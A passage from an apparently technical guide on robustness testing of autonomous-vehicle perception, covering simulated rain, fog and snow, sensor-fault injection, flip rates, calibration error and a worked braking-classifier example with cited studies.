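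Three weeks after the recording, the robot reached its goal on 10 of 11 trips, though its median route was 2.4 times as long as the shortest one. This result reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't show how closely the approximation matches a real change in light.

Bruce and colleagues add the same amount to every pixel. To multiply brightness by s instead, the tester can replace ξ·J with

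(s − 1) · Σ (pixel value × rate of change of the feature with that pixel)

where the sum covers all pixels. The approximation holds only for small changes. Take the small network from earlier, with the output 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x − 2), as a one-feature encoder. At x = 1.8 the output is −0.6 and falls by 2 for each unit of x. For a factor of 1.1, the approximation gives −0.96, which is exactly right. For a factor of 1.3, it gives −1.68, but the true output is −0.32, because x has passed 2 and the output is rising again. The tester should therefore run the encoder on a sample of images with the full brightness change and compare the features.

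### Learning the errors of a real detector

Wong and colleagues, then at Uber's self-driving division, introduced errors into the list of detected objects by distorting the true positions of all road users. They gave the distorted list to the planning software. An engineer can sketch such a scene in minutes, without any sensor data.

They compared five ways of producing the errors:

- No errors at all.
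- Normally distributed errors in the position, size and heading of each object, with some objects deleted at random. The size errors act on the logarithm of the size, so they are random scale factors.
- Errors drawn from a more flexible distribution fitted to the real detector's errors, again with random deletions.
- Errors that a network predicts from each object's own size and movement.
- Errors that a larger network predicts from the whole scene, including the road map and the areas hidden from view. This is the only version that can also invent objects.

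To judge the results, they ran the planner once with the real detector's output and once with the simulated output. The table shows how far apart the two planned positions were after three seconds, and how well the simulation reproduced collisions. The last column is calculated from the two overlap measures they report.

| Errors | Difference in position | Real collisions reproduced | False collisions per 100 real ones |
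|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 cm | 58% | 10 |
| Normal | 15.9 cm | 93% | 169 |
| Fitted distribution | 18.0 cm | 94% | 271 |
| Predicted from the object | 7.0 cm | 64% | 10 |
| Predicted from the scene | 5.6 cm | 74% | 14 |

"Real" collisions here are those the planner would cause when using the real detector's output. Random errors reproduced nearly all of them, but only by producing so many collisions that most were false. Even errors drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones did worse than no errors, probably because a real detector makes its mistakes in particular places, such as behind a parked car, while random errors affect every object alike.

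Scaling features at random can give a misleading flip rate, even when the factor has the right average size and spread, if it ignores which objects the weather affects. A learned model avoids this problem, but it describes only one detector in the conditions of its training data. To learn the errors that rain causes, the tester needs the detector's output and the objects' true positions from drives in rain.

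### From corruption benchmarks to a fault-injection toolkit

The next option is to distort the images, point clouds or radar scans themselves. Standard sets of these distortions, called corruption benchmarks, began with image classification. ImageNet-C applied simulated corruptions to ordinary photographs, and ModelNet40-C later applied 15 types of corruption to point clouds of single objects.

In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022), Li, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to whole street scenes. They applied 25 corruptions at five severities to 7,481 lidar scans from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded mostly in clear weather, and tested eight detectors. Average precision for cars was about 85% on clean data and fell by an average of 11 percentage points on the corrupted scans. A 2023 benchmark by Dong and colleagues covered 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data,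 including alignment errors between the two.

Possenti and colleagues have since released an open-source toolkit with 94 routines for camera, lidar and radar. It sorts them by cause.

| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | 8 | 3 | Ageing laser |
| Environment | 13 | 10 | 11 | Rain, dirt on the window |
| Calibration | 4 | 2 | 3 | Sensor turned on its mount |
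| Software | 6 | 4 | 6 | Delayed or lost frames |
| Combined | 3 | 3 | 3 | Cracked lens with condensation |

Most routines have four severities: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. Some use a physical formula. For example, the lidar routines for fog and snow apply the same two-way exponential loss as the rain model. They also delete every point beyond the visibility distance, which they calculate from the attenuation with a relation equivalent to the earlier fog formula. Possenti and colleagues use this relation only to set the severity, and caution that it does not model how far a lidar can detect objects.

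Other routines do more than scale features. The most severe delay makes the lidar data eight frames old, or 0.8 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a pedestrian 30 m away appears to be 38 m away, and the braking classifier's score drops to −0.6. The delay adds an error that depends on speed, so multiplying distances by a fixed factor can't reproduce it.

The toolkit applies each fault in bursts of consecutive frames. A crack or a patch of dirt keeps the same shape throughout a burst, while effects such as fog can vary from frame to frame. Gradual faults, such as an ageing laser, can grow from mild to extreme. For every frame, the toolkit records the fault, its cause, its severity and the random seed, so another tester can recreate the distortion.

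Each frame receives at most one fault. None of the combined routines pairs rain in the air with water on the sensor, so the tester has to add that combination. The radar routines change echo strength and angle but not Doppler speed, so they cannot distort closing speeds measured by radar.

Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that their routines imitate what a fault looks like in the data and do not simulate how light or radio waves travel. Most severity settings are rough choices that nobody has yet matched to measurements, and the team leaves comparison with real rain and snow to future work. They demonstrate the faults on one frame per sensor, and for some pictures they tried 100 random patterns and picked the one with the most visible effect. They advise reading results as "sensitivity evidence rather than as quantitative safety figures". A tester can use the toolkit to find which faults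 change a decision, but not to estimate how often a severe rainstorm would change one.

### When a factor is enough

Scaling is enough when the weather or a fault removes a fixed share of a signal and the sensor still records the rest. Examples are loss of amplifier gain, contrast or echo power. If a quarter of the elements in a radar antenna fail, the toolkit's formula gives a loss of 2.5 dB, which multiplies echo power by 0.56 at every distance. The factor can also vary with distance, as it does in rain, if the tester knows how it varies.

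Scaling fails for false returns, missing objects, occlusion and errors that last from frame to frame. The braking classifier shows why.

As the raindrop example showed, a false return close ahead can make the vehicle brake on an empty road. If the software detects nothing and reports a default distance of 200 m and closing speed of 10 m/s, a distance factor would have to fall below 0.175 to cause the same mistake. None of the steady distance errors described so far is nearly that large.

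Missed objects cause the opposite error, because a test that only scales the features leaves them out and underestimates how often the vehicle fails to brake. The detector that Wong and colleagues simulated found 78% of pedestrians. In the original scene, independent 10% errors in distance and speed stop the vehicle from braking about 12% of the time. If the detector also misses 22% of pedestrians, and the vehicle doesn't brake for those it misses, the share rises to 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.12, or about 31%.

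An occluded pedestrian produces no reading until they come into view, and then a correct one. If a parked van hides someone until the car is 15 m away, braking starts at 15 m instead of 35 m. A distance factor of 2.33 would delay braking by the same amount, but it would also change the 15 m reading to 35 m. The tester should instead delete the readings for as long as the van blocks the view.

Simulating errors that last across frames, as with gusts of wind, requires a scaling factor that also lasts across frames. If the software averages the score over four frames, drawing new random factors for each frame lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 12% to about 1%, but keeping the same factors for all four leaves it at 12%.

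Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, similarly distinguish noise that changes gradually from one situation to the next, such as blur or reduced contrast, from noise that changes abruptly. For example, when lidar pulses from a small self-driving race car glanced off shiny surfaces, one beam measured the wall correctly and another registered a gap. A generative network can easily learn gradual noise. For lost pulses, they instead train a classifier to predict which beams fail, and set those beams to the maximum range. They report that abrupt noise changed the car's steering most, so the effects that scaling misses may be the more dangerous ones.

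The lidar benchmark supports the same conclusion. Deleting random points across the scene, which is close to scaling the point count, lowered the average precision for cars by only 0.7 points. Cutting connected patches out of the objects lowered it by 15.5 points. The comparison is rough because Li, Wang and colleagues did not match the number of lidar points removed, but it suggests that where points are missing matters as well as how many.

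### Real recordings to compare with

Boreas and the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) are good public starting points for rain and snow. Boreas has about 7,100 labelled frames with sun, cloud, rain and snow, recorded from a vehicle with a camera, a 128-beam lidar and a rotating radar that measures distance and angle. It shows some places in both clear weather and rain, so the two conditions can be compared directly. CADC has about 7,000 labelled frames from winter driving, with ten object classes compared with four in Boreas.

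Counting frames overstates how much weather a dataset covers. Li, Wang and colleagues count only four rainy and five snowy scenes in Boreas. Frames from one drive share the same rain, the same dirt on the sensors and much of the same traffic, so thousands of frames may amount to four measurements of rain. The scaling factors also depend on the sensor. A public dataset can show whether a factor has the right form, but the tester needs recordings from the vehicle's own sensors to set its value.

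### Checking a factor in four steps

The tester collects matched data by driving the same route in clear and bad weather, with the same sensors, and recording the rain rate or visibility. Parked cars, walls and signs are useful because their true positions stay the same.

For each feature, the tester compares the distribution of real bad-weather values with that of scaled clear-weather values, separately for near and far objects, because an average over all distances can match even if the scaling factor is too high nearby and too low far away. The comparison should also include pairs of features, since scaling distance and speed separately can produce combinations that never occur on the road.

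To find the scaling factor for distance, the tester can plot the bad-weather reading for each fixed object against its clear-weather reading. If the points fall on a straight line through the origin, one factor is enough, and it equals the slope. If the line misses the origin, the error also has an offset.

For echo power, the tester divides the bad-weather value by the clear-weather value at each distance and takes the logarithm. If the earlier formula for rain and a wet window holds, then

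log₁₀ s = log₁₀ s_w − γd/5,000

which is also a straight line. Its slope gives the attenuation γ in the air and its value at zero distance gives the factor s_w for the window. For example, factors of 0.43 at 30 m and 0.30 at 100 m give an attenuation of about 11 dB/km and a window factor of 0.5. Weak echoes can distort this fit, because those below the detection threshold are missing and the average of the rest makes the loss look too small. Surfaces bright enough to stay above the threshold in both conditions avoid this problem.

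To check the simulation, the tester runs the same classifier on clear data, scaled clear data and real bad-weather data, all from drives that were not used to fit the scaling factors. The simulated drop is the accuracy on clear data minus the accuracy on scaled data, and the real drop is the accuracy on clear data minus the accuracy on bad-weather data. If the simulated drop is much smaller than the real one, the factors are too mild or scaling misses some effect of the weather, and the tester should try distorting the objects or the raw data. If it is much larger, the simulation is too harsh or contains an artefact.

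The last step is necessary because two sets of data can look alike and still affect the classifier differently. Conversely, Waite and colleagues note that if a simulated scan loses the beam right next to the one lost in the real scan, a beam-by-beam comparison counts an error, though the car may steer the same way. They therefore compare the vehicle's behavior on real and simulated data, such as its steering command or the number of unsafe events.

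### Can a classifier tell simulated snow from clear weather?

To check their simulated snow and fog, Li, Wang and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise real snow in lidar scans from Boreas and another to recognise real fog in scans from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded in bad weather. They then tested both classifiers on KITTI scans with simulated weather.

| Weather | Accuracy on real data | Accuracy on simulated data |
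|---|---|---|
| Snow | 99.11% | 97.13% |
| Fog | 80.00% | 92.60% |

They also compared the classifiers' internal features for real, simulated and clear scans using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is near zero when the sets are alike. Real and simulated snow were 0.05 apart, and both were 0.14 from clear weather. Real and simulated fog were 0.03 apart, and 0.12 to 0.13 from clear weather. The exact values mean little because they calculated the distances after compressing the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a visualization method that does not preserve distances well.

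The results show that the simulated weather has the features a classifier uses to recognise snow or fog. However, the classifier did better on simulated fog than on real fog, perhaps because the simulated fog is more uniform or more obvious.

How easily a classifier recognises simulated weather is also a poor guide to how much that weather affects a detector. The simulated fog was easy to recognise, but it lowered the average precision for cars by only 1.9 points. Rain's effect on real scans was too subtle for a classifier to learn, so Li, Wang and colleagues compared real and simulated rain by eye. Yet the simulated rain lowered precision by about 26 points. The drop was nearly the same at every severity, with 27.1 points at both the mildest and the harshest, although heavier rain should do more harm. One of their explanations is that many KITTI points have a recorded strength of zero, which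 stays the same at any rain rate. If so, most of the drop comes from how the simulation interacts with the dataset, and a comparison with the drop in real rain would have revealed this.

Simulated snow gave more plausible results, with losses growing from 27 to 67 points as severity increased. But even the mildest level may be too harsh. In tests by Hahner and colleagues, real heavy snow lowered the best detector's score by about 13% relative to clear weather, while the mildest simulated snow reduced the KITTI detectors' scores by about 32%. The comparison is not conclusive because the datasets, detectors and scoring rules differ.

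### Real snowfall beside simulated rain and fog

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested camera images instead of lidar scans. They trained three networks on images of single objects, such as pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs, cropped from the BDD100K driving dataset. Each network classified the object and predicted a box around it. The test images included real snowfall from CADC as well as simulated rain and fog.

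Heavy simulated rain pushed label accuracy below 80% and the average error in bounding box coordinates above 10 pixels. It harmed the labels more than the boxes, while heavy fog harmed the boxes more. A tester who checks only label accuracy could therefore miss much of the damage from fog. If a vehicle estimates distance from the height of the box, errors in the box also affect the braking classifier's input.

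The study doesn't show whether the simulations are accurate, because it compares real snow with simulated rain and fog rather than simulated snow. Diet and colleagues also cite earlier work that found little or no correlation between image classifiers' robustness to artificial distortions and their robustness to natural ones.

The snowy pictures also come from a different dataset than the training pictures, so the camera and the surroundings change along with the weather. The tester can separate these effects by including clear pictures from the camera that took the snowy ones. Suppose a classifier scores 92% on clear pictures from the training camera, 86% on clear pictures from the second camera and 80% on snowy pictures from the second camera. Snow then accounts for 6 points of the 12-point drop, and a simulation of snow should reproduce only those 6.

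## Running the test and reading the results

The order of steps in a scale test matters because applying the scaling factor at the wrong point simulates a different error. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual decisions change, so the choice of metrics also matters.

### Fixing the model and the data

The tester first freezes everything except the distortion: the model's weights, the preprocessing code, the decision threshold and the vehicle's normalisation mode. The test scenes have to come from drives not used in training.

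Splitting the data by individual frame isn't enough, because nearly identical neighbouring frames can end up in both the training and the test data. In *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention*, Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026) predict whether each car on a freeway will keep its lane, move left or move right. They cut the recordings into overlapping seven-second windows and put all windows from one group of trajectories into the same subset, so no car appears in both training and test data.

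Before applying any factor, the tester should run the clean data twice with different random seeds. Most classifiers give identical outputs both times. If a model makes random choices, some outputs will differ. A flip rate under distortion then means little unless it is clearly higher than the flip rate between the two clean runs.

### One table of factors

The next table lists the main factors from the earlier sections. It leaves out false returns, missing objects and blocked views, which the tester has to simulate by inserting or deleting data.

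| Condition | Feature | Change | What has to change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, 25 mm/h | Lidar echo power | 0.85 at 30 m, 0.59 at 100 m; a wet window multiplies both by 0.5–0.75 | Lidar point count |
| Rain, 25 mm/h | Radar echo power | 0.85–0.87 at 30 m, 0.59–0.63 at 100 m | Detection range |
| Rain, 25 mm/h | Pixel brightness | Multiply by t and add A(1 − t), with t = 0.92 at 30 m and 0.77 at 100 m | Contrast |
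| Snow, visibility 1 km | Lidar echo power | 0.79 at 30 m, 0.46 at 100 m | Lidar point count |
| Melting ice on the radome | Radar echo power | From 0.91 down to as little as 0.001, then up to 1 | Detection range |
| Icy road | Wheel speed | 1.11 at 10% slip under power, 0.80 at 20% slip while braking | Pedestrian speeds calculated from it; the correct label |
| Rain, 20 mm/h | Walking speed | 0.74 | Pedestrian's position in every frame |
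| Camera tilted by 0.5° | Camera distance | 1.21 or 0.85 at 30 m | All other camera distances, and speeds calculated from them |

Features that respond to the same weather should be scaled for the same severity, though not necessarily by the same factor. The simplest way to do this is to choose one rain rate for each scene and calculate the lidar, radar and camera factors from it. If the tester drew the three factors separately, some scenes would combine heavy rain for the lidar with dry air for the radar.

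### From raw value to model input

The lane-change study is a good example of the order of operations, although its noise is additive. Asamoah and colleagues convert speeds, accelerations and gaps from feet to metres, add normally distributed noise, and recalculate the time to collision from the noisy gaps and speeds. They standardise the features only after these steps, using the mean and standard deviation of the original training data. They leave lane numbers and other categories unchanged.

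A scale test follows the same steps but multiplies the feature instead of adding to it. Recalculating derived features is just as important. If a pedestrian is 30 m away and the closing speed is 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds. A distance factor of 1.2 should raise it to 3.6 seconds, and leaving it at 3 would give the classifier an inconsistent distance, speed and time.

As with batch normalisation, the tester has to keep the training statistics, because statistics recalculated from the scaled data would cancel the scaling factor.

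In the lane-change study, accuracy fell from 90.12% without noise to 86.52% at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 68.04% at 0.5. Recall, the share of true cases that the model finds, fell less for cars that kept their lane (from 95% to 79%) than for moves to the left (from 92% to 69%) or right (from 90% to 67%). A lane change begins with a small sideways movement, which noise easily hides.

The study uses the same standard deviation for every feature regardless of its unit, so 0.5 means 0.5 m for a gap and 0.5 m/s² for an acceleration. An error of 0.5 m hardly matters for a gap of 50 m, but 0.5 m/s² can exceed the acceleration itself in steady traffic. The results therefore don't show which feature caused the loss. Scale factors avoid this problem because they have no units, but they would barely change the sideways movement at the start of a lane change, which is close to zero.

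### Sweeping the severity

Testing a single factor shows only whether the output changes at that factor, so the tester should sweep a range of factors to find where it starts to change. The sweep should begin at 1 and move in both directions in equal ratios, for example 0.69, 0.83, 1, 1.2 and 1.44. For weather that involves several linked factors, it makes more sense to sweep the rain rate or visibility and recalculate the factors at each step. The range should extend past the worst expected weather, because a classifier that fails in slightly worse conditions has little safety margin.

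Five weather settings at three levels each give 243 combinations, and a sixth would triple that. A practical compromise is to sweep each condition alone and then test the combinations that occur on the road, such as rain with a wet lidar window.

### Harmful and helpful flips

For each input, the tester stores the clean output next to the distorted one. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, divides the changes into harmful flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong, and helpful flips, where a wrong answer becomes correct. With n inputs,

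change in accuracy = (helpful − harmful) / n

flip rate = (helpful + harmful) / n

*TIVS* (2026) derives both formulas and notes that accuracy stays constant whenever the two counts are equal. The flip rate formula holds for two classes. With more classes, a wrong answer can also change to a different wrong answer, which raises the flip rate without affecting accuracy.

*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) gives an example from software that locates buttons on a computer screen. A change in visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, or 14.9%. Of these, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

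Comparing the counts of harmful and helpful flips helps explain a failure. Similar counts suggest that many inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can push them across in either direction. Many more harmful than helpful flips suggest that the distortion removes information the model needs. In one *VLM-RobustBench* test, harmful flips rose from 1.8% at low severity to 6.3% at high severity, while helpful flips stayed between 1.1% and 1.8%.

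### Missed pedestrians and calibration

Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, combines results across all confidence thresholds. A vehicle uses only one threshold, so the tester should count how many pedestrians the detector misses at that threshold. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) chose a threshold that kept the share of missed objects at or below 20% on clear days. At night, the same detector and threshold missed 28 to 36% of objects.

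The results also have to include false alarms alongside missed objects, since lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. To bring the miss rate back to 20% at night, Taylor and colleagues had to accept 43 to 117 false alarms per image, though these are early results from unfinished work.

Calibration measures whether a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

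ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a confidence bin holds 200 detections with an average confidence of 90% but only 150 are correct, the gap in that bin is 15 percentage points. ECE covers only the objects the detector reports. A missed pedestrian has no confidence value, so a detector can be well calibrated and still miss many objects.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear-day scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. They report the ECE alongside accuracy. Average precision dropped by up to 62.9% at night. They also report that weather affects buses most, but their fog images contain only 23 buses, so a few detections could change that result.

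The paper's measure of the drop in score replaces every improvement with zero, so random variation alone can look like a drop. If the score falls by 4% in one condition and rises by 4% in another, the average change is zero, but the measure gives an average drop of 2%. A tester can easily avoid this by keeping the sign of each change when averaging.

### Intervals from paired data

Each reported percentage needs a confidence interval. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap, which suits flip rates well. The program draws clean–distorted pairs at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, then recalculates the flip rate. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting flip rates.

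With 500 independent pairs and a flip rate of 12%, the interval runs from about 9% to 15%. But frames from one drive are not independent, so the program should draw whole drives instead of frames. If the 500 pairs come from only ten drives, the interval could be several times as wide.

The bootstrap fails when the tester observes no misses, because every resample also contains none. The tester can instead estimate an upper limit on the miss rate by dividing 3 by the number of pedestrians. If the classifier misses none of 300 pedestrians, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

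### Driving in the dark with almost the same average error

In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA show how much an average can hide. They tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion as input. It outputs a planned trajectory of 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds and a short written explanation, such as keeping distance because of a vehicle ahead.

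They ran the model on 1,996 recorded scenarios, first with clean images and then under eight distortions, which they applied to all cameras at once. The mean error is the average distance between the planned positions and the car's actual positions. The last two columns compare each distorted output with the clean output for the same scenario.

| Condition | Mean error | Explanations changed | Trajectories past the 5 m threshold |
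|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Light fog, bright images and dark images all have a mean error of 2.06 m, but the share of trajectories past the threshold ranges from 18% to 52%. A tester who looked only at the mean error would rank the three as equal. The increase for dark images is not statistically significant.

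The mean error can stay constant even when the trajectories change, because the error measures distance from the true path but not direction. If the clean trajectory runs 2 m to the left of the true path and the dark one runs 2 m to the right, both have an error of 2 m, but they are 4 m apart. Across many scenarios, some trajectories also move closer to the true path while others move away from it, and these changes can cancel in the mean.

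The 5 m threshold is much stricter than allowing 5 m at each position, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the deviation as the norm of the difference between two whole trajectories. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 positions. If two trajectories are a constant distance apart, the norm is √64 = 8 times that distance, so a norm of 5 m corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.6 m per position.

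The other results confirm this reading. The deviation averages about 10.2 m over all distorted runs, but an average distance per position could not exceed the sum of the clean and distorted errors, which is at most 2.00 + 2.30 = 4.30 m.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj overstate the effect when they describe deviations above 5 m as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds". If two trajectories drift apart steadily, a norm of 5 m means they are about 1.1 m apart after 6.4 seconds, less than a third of a lane's width. So in the dark, about half of the trajectories changed noticeably, but this figure doesn't show that half of the cars would have left their lanes.

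The changed explanations are also harder to interpret than they look, because a single different word counts as a change. Many changes do seem meaningful, since the deviation averages 21.8 m (about 2.7 m per position) when the explanation changes and 4.1 m (about 0.5 m per position) when it doesn't. But the model's wording is partly random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the seed to 42 before every run, which makes each run repeatable but doesn't show how easily the wording changes. A tiny difference in the image can still change one word and alter the rest of the sentence.

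Repeating the clean runs with a second seed would show how many explanations change without any distortion. This matters most for the weakest noise, which adds only 0.01 m to the mean error but changes 18.1% of the explanations. The mean error also varies between results. For noise of σ = 30, the normal model's error is 2.07 m in the main results but 1.97 m in the comparison with a version that has explanations switched off. The 0.10 m gap may come from a different selection of scenarios, but it is larger than the effect of darkness.

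A brightness factor of 0.4 is a 2.5-fold reduction, while 1.6 is only a 1.6-fold increase, so darkness may look worse than glare simply because the change is larger. The four noise levels are evenly spaced, and the mean error rises by 0.06, 0.09 and then 0.14 m between them. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to these four points, but the growing increases suggest that the line would underestimate the error at stronger noise.

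Averages over all scenarios also hide differences between them, so results for each type of scene are worth reporting separately. The model had its lowest clean error, 1.75 m, when following another vehicle, but heavy noise raised that error by 0.34 m, more than the average increase of 0.30 m across all scenarios. The study used recordings, so it can't show whether any changed trajectory would have caused a crash.

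### Stop signs in simulated weather

A flip rate describes one model. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five object detectors on the same images and measured how much they agreed. The team, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the CARLA simulator to simulate a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph.

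At each distance, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five detectors' confidence that the sign was there, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the mean had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and not drop below that again. The rule is strict enough that four detectors with a confidence of 0.9 can't make up for a fifth that misses the sign, because the mean is then only 0.72.

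The first set of tests covered 972 scenarios, which combined five settings for cloud, rain, fog and the sun's position, each at three levels, with four degrees of obstruction. Fog density and the sun's height had the largest effect among the weather settings. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstructions, including signs with altered colours and textures. The table shows some of the failures.

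| Scenario | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it stays above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Parked ambulance, clear weather | 0 | 13.5 m |
| Parked ambulance, rain at night | Near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Parked ambulance, rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Parked ambulance, rain and fog at night | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree, extreme rain with fog | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 | 8 m |
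| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance accounts for most of the delay in the first four rows. It pushes reliable detection back to 13.5 m in clear weather, and bad weather then delays it by only another 1 to 2.5 m. These examples show that the detectors can fail, but they provide little evidence about the effect of weather alone. Vassilev and colleagues describe many scenarios as robust without giving a failure rate.

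The test also uses the dry stopping distance for every scenario, including those with heavy rain. The paper's formula gives 50.7 m for a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A rainy scenario could therefore pass the test even though the car would need twice the assumed distance to stop.

A high standard deviation in confidence means that the detectors disagree, but a low one can mean that they all miss the sign. This happened on a real drive at 25 mph with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At the stopping distance of 19 m, the mean confidence was about zero with almost no spread, and it passed 0.75 only at about 13 m.

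On a second drive, at 10 mph, the mean confidence stayed above 0.75 from 28 m to 12 m, dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 near 10 m, and recovered by 7 m. A test on single frames could easily miss this drop, so the tester should plot confidence against distance for the whole approach. Both drives confirm the effect of an obstruction, but checking the simulated weather requires the comparison with real recordings described earlier.

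### Mistakes and how they show

Five mistakes can spoil a scale test, and each leaves signs in the results.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Scaling after standardisation | Inputs at the training average never change, and distances below it shrink when they should grow |
| Impossible values | Pixels above 255, fractional lidar points or distances beyond the sensor's range |
| One seed | The result changes noticeably when the tester repeats the test with another seed |
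| Independent factors where weather moves all features together | Features contradict each other, such as a distance that drops by 1 m in a tenth of a second at a closing speed of 5 m/s |
| Testing only the severities used in training | Few flips at the tested factors, but many between or beyond them |

Scaled values should stay within the limits of the real sensor. With a brightness factor of 1.6, every pixel above 159 exceeds the maximum of 255. A real camera would record 255, so the tester should clip the value to 255 and note how many pixels this affects. The number of lidar points must be a whole number, which is another reason to delete individual points instead of scaling the count.

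Scaling features by independent factors can make a classifier look better or worse than it is, because the flip probability depends on how weather makes errors in the features correlate. The earlier example with speed and distance showed this effect.

To test one finished classifier, the tester only has to draw new random factors several times, using a different seed each time. To compare two designs or training methods, the tester also has to train each one several times with different seeds, because the starting weights and the order of the training data affect the result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs of a language model was about twice the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that even proven robustness varies greatly with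 the seed.

Mahin and colleagues trained each detector with a single seed, so small differences between their detectors may be due to chance. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) does better by using ten runs, each with new starting weights and, where the distortion is random, newly distorted data.

The last mistake becomes likely once engineers retrain a classifier on scaled data. Geng and colleagues, for example, trained networks on darkened images, and the networks still failed at the most extreme factors. A narrower test would have missed those failures. The tester should keep some severities, and preferably some types of distortion, out of the training data.

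### Results for the braking classifier

Suppose the test set has 500 scenes with a closing speed of 10 m/s and pedestrians at distances from 10 to 60 m, spaced 10 cm apart. Braking is correct for the 230 pedestrians nearer than 33 m. The classifier brakes for anyone nearer than 35 m, so even on clean data it brakes needlessly for 20 pedestrians. The calibration error compares the probability of "brake" with the share of scenes in which braking is correct, in each of ten bins.

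| Distortion | Accuracy | Flip rate | Missed pedestrians | Needless braking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | – | 0 | 20 | 14% |
| Distance × 0.9 | 88.2% | 7.8% | 0 | 59 | 16% |
| Distance × 1.1 | 97.6% | 6.4% | 12 | 0 | 11% |
| Distance × 1.2 | 92.4% | 11.6% | 38 | 0 | 12% |
| Distance and speed × 1.2 | 97.6% | 1.6% | 0 | 12 | 11% |

Scaling the distance feature by 1.1 raises accuracy from 96.0% to 97.6%, but the vehicle now fails to brake for 12 pedestrians. Accuracy still rises because the scaling also corrects the 20 cases of needless braking. Scaling both features by 1.2 gives the same accuracy with no missed pedestrians.

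Accuracy also ranks the errors in the wrong order. It is lowest, at 88.2%, when distances read 10% too short, which only causes needless braking. When distances read 20% too long, accuracy is higher, at 92.4%, but the system doesn't brake for 38 of the 230 pedestrians (17%). Calibration error doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is lower in that row than on clean data.

Because the scenes are evenly spaced, these percentages have no sampling error. If the 230 pedestrians were a random sample from real drives, 12 misses would mean a miss rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%.

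A finer sweep shows that the first misses appear at a distance factor of about 1.06, or 35/33.

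## What to do when the classifier fails the test

The remedy depends on why the classifier failed. Some failures can be fixed in software, while others call for a cleaner sensor, slower driving or not driving at all.

| Problem | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A steady proportional error | Divide by the factor, or use ratios of features | The correction does harm once the error changes |
| Errors anywhere within a known range | Retrain on scaled or weather-corrupted data | More needless braking, possible losses in other conditions |
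| One degraded sensor | Give that sensor less weight | Needs another sensor that still works |
| Conditions the software doesn't recognise | Add a monitor for weather or noise | False alarms |
| Water, snow or dirt on a sensor | Clean or heat it | Extra hardware, and no effect on rain or fog in the air |
| Whatever remains | Drive more slowly, or not at all | Slower or suspended service |

After each change the tester has to repeat the whole sweep, because a remedy for one condition can make another worse.

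### Correcting a proportional error

If distance readings are too long by a factor of s and engineers can estimate s, the software can divide every reading by s. They can estimate it from the earlier plot of bad-weather readings against clear-weather readings of parked cars and signs. In the original scene, dividing by 1.2 turns a reading of 36 m back into 30 m and restores the score of 1.

Correcting for a sensor fault introduces an error once the fault clears. Suppose a sensor reads 10% too short and the software divides its readings by 0.9. When the sensor recovers, a pedestrian at 32 m appears to be at 35.6 m, and a vehicle traveling at 10 m/s doesn't brake. A leftover correction for readings that were too long does less harm, since it only makes pedestrians seem closer. The software therefore needs a recent estimate of the sensor's error, especially before it increases a measured distance.

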